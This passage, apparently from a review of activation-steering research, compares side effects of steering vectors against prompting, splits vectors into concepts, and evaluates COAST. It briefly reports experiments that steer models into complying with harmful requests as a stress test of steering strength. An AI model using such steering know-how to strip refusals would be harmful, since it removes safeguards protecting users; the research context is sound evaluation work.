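| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecast with map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast beats cosine similarity but is still well below the limit. Across all 67 behaviours, its correlations drop to between 0.22 and 0.30. The map does not seem to be the main problem, because when the researchers steered the model and gave the same probes the real change in activation, the ranking clearly improved only in Gemma 3 12B. The probes were trained on ordinary text and may be less accurate on activations that steering has moved away from those that ordinary text produces.

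A developer probably cares most about whether a side effect will be an increase or a decrease. The forecast predicted the sign correctly for 68%, 78% and 71% of the effects in its top 10% by predicted size in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would be right 50–58% of the time. Cosine similarity was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own largest predictions, and the differences between the two methods are too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast's main advantage over cosine similarity is that it also covers behaviours without a working steering vector.

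The top 10% of the forecast's predictions contained only about a fifth of the largest measured effects, although it got the sign right for at least 90% of those. Listing the behaviours that usually move a lot found more of the largest effects, but this works only if someone has already measured the matrix. The forecast is therefore useful for deciding what to test first, but the tests are still needed when it predicts no large effects.

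Human checks only weakly support the ratings. A second model agreed closely with the judge, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers it re-rated. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the agreement met the researchers' own standard on only four.

### Steering compared with prompting

Measuring how changing one behaviour shifts another does not show whether a different method would have done the job better. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models. Nineteen are activation steering methods, two are prompts, and two change the weights. Eleven of the 15 measures in its test suite, SteerScope, are for side effects, and they cover fluency, relevance to the user's request, knowledge, maths, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness,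 bias, harmful answers and needless refusals.

The goal is to make the model mention a concept, such as a topic or a kind of text, in answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini rates how clearly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. All single-site methods steer the residual stream at layer 20. The other methods include one that steers all layers and one that steers four.

To combine the side effects, the researchers divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the plain average:

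$$D(\alpha)=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0)-x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on measure $j$ at strength $\alpha$, with the sign reversed if a lower score is better, and $s_j$ is the range. A value of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

On both models, any activation steering method that had a larger target effect than prompting also had more side effects. For each concept, the prompt was a short instruction written by another language model. The most effective steering method was PSR applied at all layers. PSR learns to imitate the effect of a prompt, using a vector and a gate that sets the vector's strength for each token. Applied at all layers, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12.

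Weighting eleven measures equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, the result held in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, it held in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A developer who cares only about a few measures, such as maths and needless refusals, might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

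Some steering methods have a stronger effect than prompting but cause more damage, and weak steering can have fewer side effects but a smaller effect. The result therefore does not mean that prompting beats every method on both measures. Varying the steering strength also gives a range of trade-offs between effect and side effects, while a prompt gives only one.

The table shows part of a separate test on the smaller model. The test used matching requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish from an existing dataset. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 2, and a loss is a drop from the unsteered model's score in the same language.

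| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fixed instruction naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
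| PSR, layer 20 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Mean difference, layer 20 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Even in English, the mean-difference vector had only about a third of the prompt's effect and reduced fluency far more. In the other languages, its target effect stayed the same, but both losses more than doubled. A vector that seems acceptable in English tests can therefore degrade output much more in other languages, even at the same site and strength.

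These comparisons also show that side effects depend on the vector even when the site is fixed. Methods that train their intervention generally had better trade-offs than methods that compute a direction from activation statistics, although most of both kinds steer the same layer. Weak steering sometimes improved MMLU accuracy, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when the researchers reversed the vector, so the side effects do not come only from disturbing layer 20.

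The choice of layer may still partly explain some methods' poor scores in the table. Layer 20 is about halfway through the larger model but more than three quarters of the way through the smaller one, and Panickssery and colleagues' results for Llama 2 suggest that steering at that depth can come too late. However, prompting kept its rank in the larger model too.

Small differences on the three judged scores deserve little weight. An earlier study compared the same judge, using the same instructions, with five human raters. The judge's correlation with the human ratings was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between the raters. The judged answers had at most 128 tokens, so the scores would not detect text that becomes incoherent later.

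### The prompt as a place for the control signal

A prompt enters the model as extra input tokens. In every layer, these tokens add keys and values that the attention heads can attend to, whereas a steering vector shifts existing activations.

This probably explains much of the difference in side effects. A head that attends to numbers in a maths problem can give little weight to an instruction about style, because its query does not match the instruction's keys. A fixed vector in the residual stream reaches that head at full strength whatever its query. The model also computes the prompt's keys and values from ordinary text, so they are unlikely to push activations far outside their usual range. Yang and colleagues offer a simpler, compatible explanation, that prompting uses the model's existing ability to follow instructions.

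The test suits prompts particularly well, though, because the target is a concept that an instruction can name, and the instruction asks for almost exactly what the judge then checks. Sycophancy is harder to prompt away if the model doesn't recognise its own flattery, and SteerScope does not test that case. Steering strength can also be set to any value, while a prompt has no natural equivalent.

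Before trying any vector, the developer should still write a good instruction against flattery and plot the instruction's effect and side effects on the same axes as the steering curves. Most of the site comparisons lack this baseline, so even the best site in them may be worse than a sentence in the system prompt.

Safety deserves a separate check because an average across measures can hide a change in refusal. Yang and colleagues found that ranking the methods by needless refusals gave quite a different order from most other measures. They point to *SteeringSafety*, a 2026 benchmark that studies how steering towards one safety goal affects others, across nine aspects of safety. It covers side effects on safety more broadly than SteerScope does, but uses concepts chosen for safety.

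### Splitting a vector into separate concepts

If the vector causes many of the side effects, a developer could keep the injection site and remove accidental differences, such as length, from a mean-difference vector. Sparse autoencoder features can also mix concepts. For example, Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that using one to steer a model towards awareness of gender bias made its age bias worse.

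Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, try to split a mean difference into its parts. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, begins by pairing each token's activation from the positive examples with the most similar activation from a batch of negative examples and subtracting one from the other. Similar activations tend to come from similar words, so the subtraction should remove what belongs to the word and leave the difference in context.

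The researchers then train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 16 features, about four of which are active at a time, and reconstructs each difference as a positively weighted sum of feature directions. They steer the model with each direction, use a language model to describe the result, and keep the directions that have a clear and distinct effect.

One test used answers to biomedical questions as positive examples and general answers as negative ones. At the later of two layers in Qwen2.5-7B, the mean difference pushed the model towards a changing mix of immune signalling, mouse studies, disease and even fuel consumption. The method split it into four directions, for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

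To measure this, the researchers had a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each of 128 answers, then computed how similar these concepts were. A higher score means the vector's effect is more consistent across user requests. The table includes singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors without training.

| Examples | Model and layer | Mean difference | Sparse autoencoder | SVD |
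|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen, 13 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Biomedical | Qwen, 20 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Biomedical | Llama, 15 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Biomedical | Llama, 23 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Safety | Qwen, 13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Safety | Qwen, 20 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Safety | Llama, 15 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Safety | Llama, 23 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The separate directions were more consistent than the mean difference in seven of eight cases. SVD scored higher than the autoencoder in five, so the improvement does not depend on a trained network, although the two methods found different concepts. Part of the gain comes from keeping only the best directions. Randomly chosen token differences also improved on the mean difference after the same selection, though usually by less. On the safety examples, removing one identified component from the mean difference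 changed the model's behaviour, most clearly at the earlier layers.

The main experiments don't measure coherence or accuracy on unrelated tasks, so they don't show whether a consistent direction is harmless. For example, a direction could reliably make the model write about cell signalling and also make it much worse at arithmetic.

A method that rewards sparsity can also select directions that mix concepts. In the sycophancy example, the three pairs of answers differed by (3, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 0), where the first number is flattery and the second is length. The developer wants one direction for flattery, (3, 0), and one for length, (0, 1). Rebuilding the first two differences takes both directions each, and the third takes only the flattery direction, which makes five uses in all. The directions (3, 2) and (3, 0) need only four uses, because each matches one difference exactly and only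 (3, 1) requires both. The method would therefore select this second pair, although (3, 2) still mixes flattery with length.

More varied examples would help, and a developer who already suspects length can choose pairs of equal length. Dissection is more useful for finding mixtures nobody suspected. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the parts are not unique and depend on the data, the number of features and the starting point of training.

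### Choosing the least disruptive change

A second remedy accepts the steering direction as it is and changes how the activation moves towards it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define damage as unintended change along other directions that mean something to the model. If steering moves an activation from $h$ to $x$, a feature with direction $f$ changes by $f\cdot(x-h)$. Squaring this and averaging over all features gives the quantity that their method, COAST, minimises:

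$$\min_x\;(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert x\rVert=1,\quad d\cdot x=\alpha$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ is the required similarity to it, and all vectors have length one. The method restores the original length afterwards. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so the researchers estimate $\Sigma$ from ordinary text as the average of $hh^\top$. This penalizes changes more along directions where activations are often large than along directions where they are usually close to zero.

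If a change of a given size does the same damage in every direction, the best solution is to rotate the activation straight towards $d$. COAST starts from this rotated point and takes small steps that reduce the damage while keeping the activation's length and its similarity to $d$ fixed.

In an invented example with three dimensions, the steering direction is (1, 0, 0), the activation is (0, 0.8, 0.6) and the required similarity is 0.6. A change along the second dimension carries ten times the penalty of an equal change along the third. The penalty for moving along the first is the same for both methods, so the table leaves it out.

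| Method | New activation | Change in second dimension | Change in third dimension | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rotation | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | −0.16 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| COAST | (0.60, 0.73, 0.32) | −0.07 | −0.28 | 0.12 |

COAST limits changes to the heavily used second dimension and allows larger changes to the third, which is sensible if the third matters little. But some important behaviours, such as refusing a request or warning of an emergency, are rare in ordinary text, so COAST could give too little weight to the directions behind them. To address this, a developer can give chosen features more weight in the formula or estimate $\Sigma$ from text in which those features occur.

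The researchers steered four models to comply with harmful requests, a common test of strong steering, and measured accuracy on six benchmarks with 100 questions each. COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy than plain vector addition at the same target effect. Its compliance rate was also up to 30% higher than that of an existing method that rotates activations within one fixed plane.

Plain rotation towards the steering direction did almost as well as COAST. The table shows percentages averaged over the full range of steering strengths.

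| Model | Target effect, rotation | Target effect, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

The largest difference is about 2 points, and in Qwen the rotation had the slightly larger target effect. Most of the gain over vector addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length, and little from carefully weighting directions. In *Don't Lose Focus*, rotating the attention input also did much less damage than adding a vector to it, though it steered more weakly.

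Nguyen and colleagues present another result in favour of the weighting. In Qwen2.5 14B, their measure of damage had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of the six benchmarks. But each data point is one method at one strength, and stronger steering both moves activations further and lowers accuracy, so unweighted distance might have correlated with accuracy just as strongly. A better test would compare interventions of equal length that differ only in direction, as the SKOP researchers did when they split query vectors into the part they keep and the part they remove.

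### Many side effects at one site, few side effects at many

The studies with the widest range of side effects hardly vary the site, and those that vary the site measure few side effects.

| Study | Injection sites | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues | five in one layer | coherence, MMLU, perplexity, instruction following |
| Torop and colleagues | ten | incoherence, informativeness |
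| *Don't Lose Focus* | residual stream, head outputs, queries, attention input | four unrelated benchmarks, with long-text retrieval for some sites |
| Ong and colleagues | one residual-stream layer per model | 66 other behaviours |
| Yang and colleagues | mostly the residual stream at layer 20 | eleven measures of quality, ability and safety |

The two versions of PSR in SteerScope come closest to filling the gap. In the smaller Gemma model, steering all layers had a much stronger target effect than steering layer 20 alone (1.31 against 0.78) and reduced relevance and fluency less in English. This is evidence against the idea that changing less of the model always does less harm. But the all-layer version also has more trainable parameters, and each version used a different steering strength, so the number of layers may not fully explain the results.

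Nobody has measured a cross-effect matrix at attention heads, queries or values, so the finding that each vector has 22 to 33 side effects applies only to one layer of the residual stream. Injecting at three well-chosen heads might cause five side effects. It might also cause just as many as injecting into the residual stream, because the heads' output enters the same stream and later layers read it in the same way.

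The developer could compare sites by measuring only the sycophancy row of the matrix at each one. A full matrix takes about 128,000 answers per model, while one row with 96 prompts, five strengths and four samples takes 1,920, or 9,600 for five sites. If the developer first matches the strengths so that every site reduces sycophancy by the same amount, the five rows would show which site changes the fewest other behaviours.
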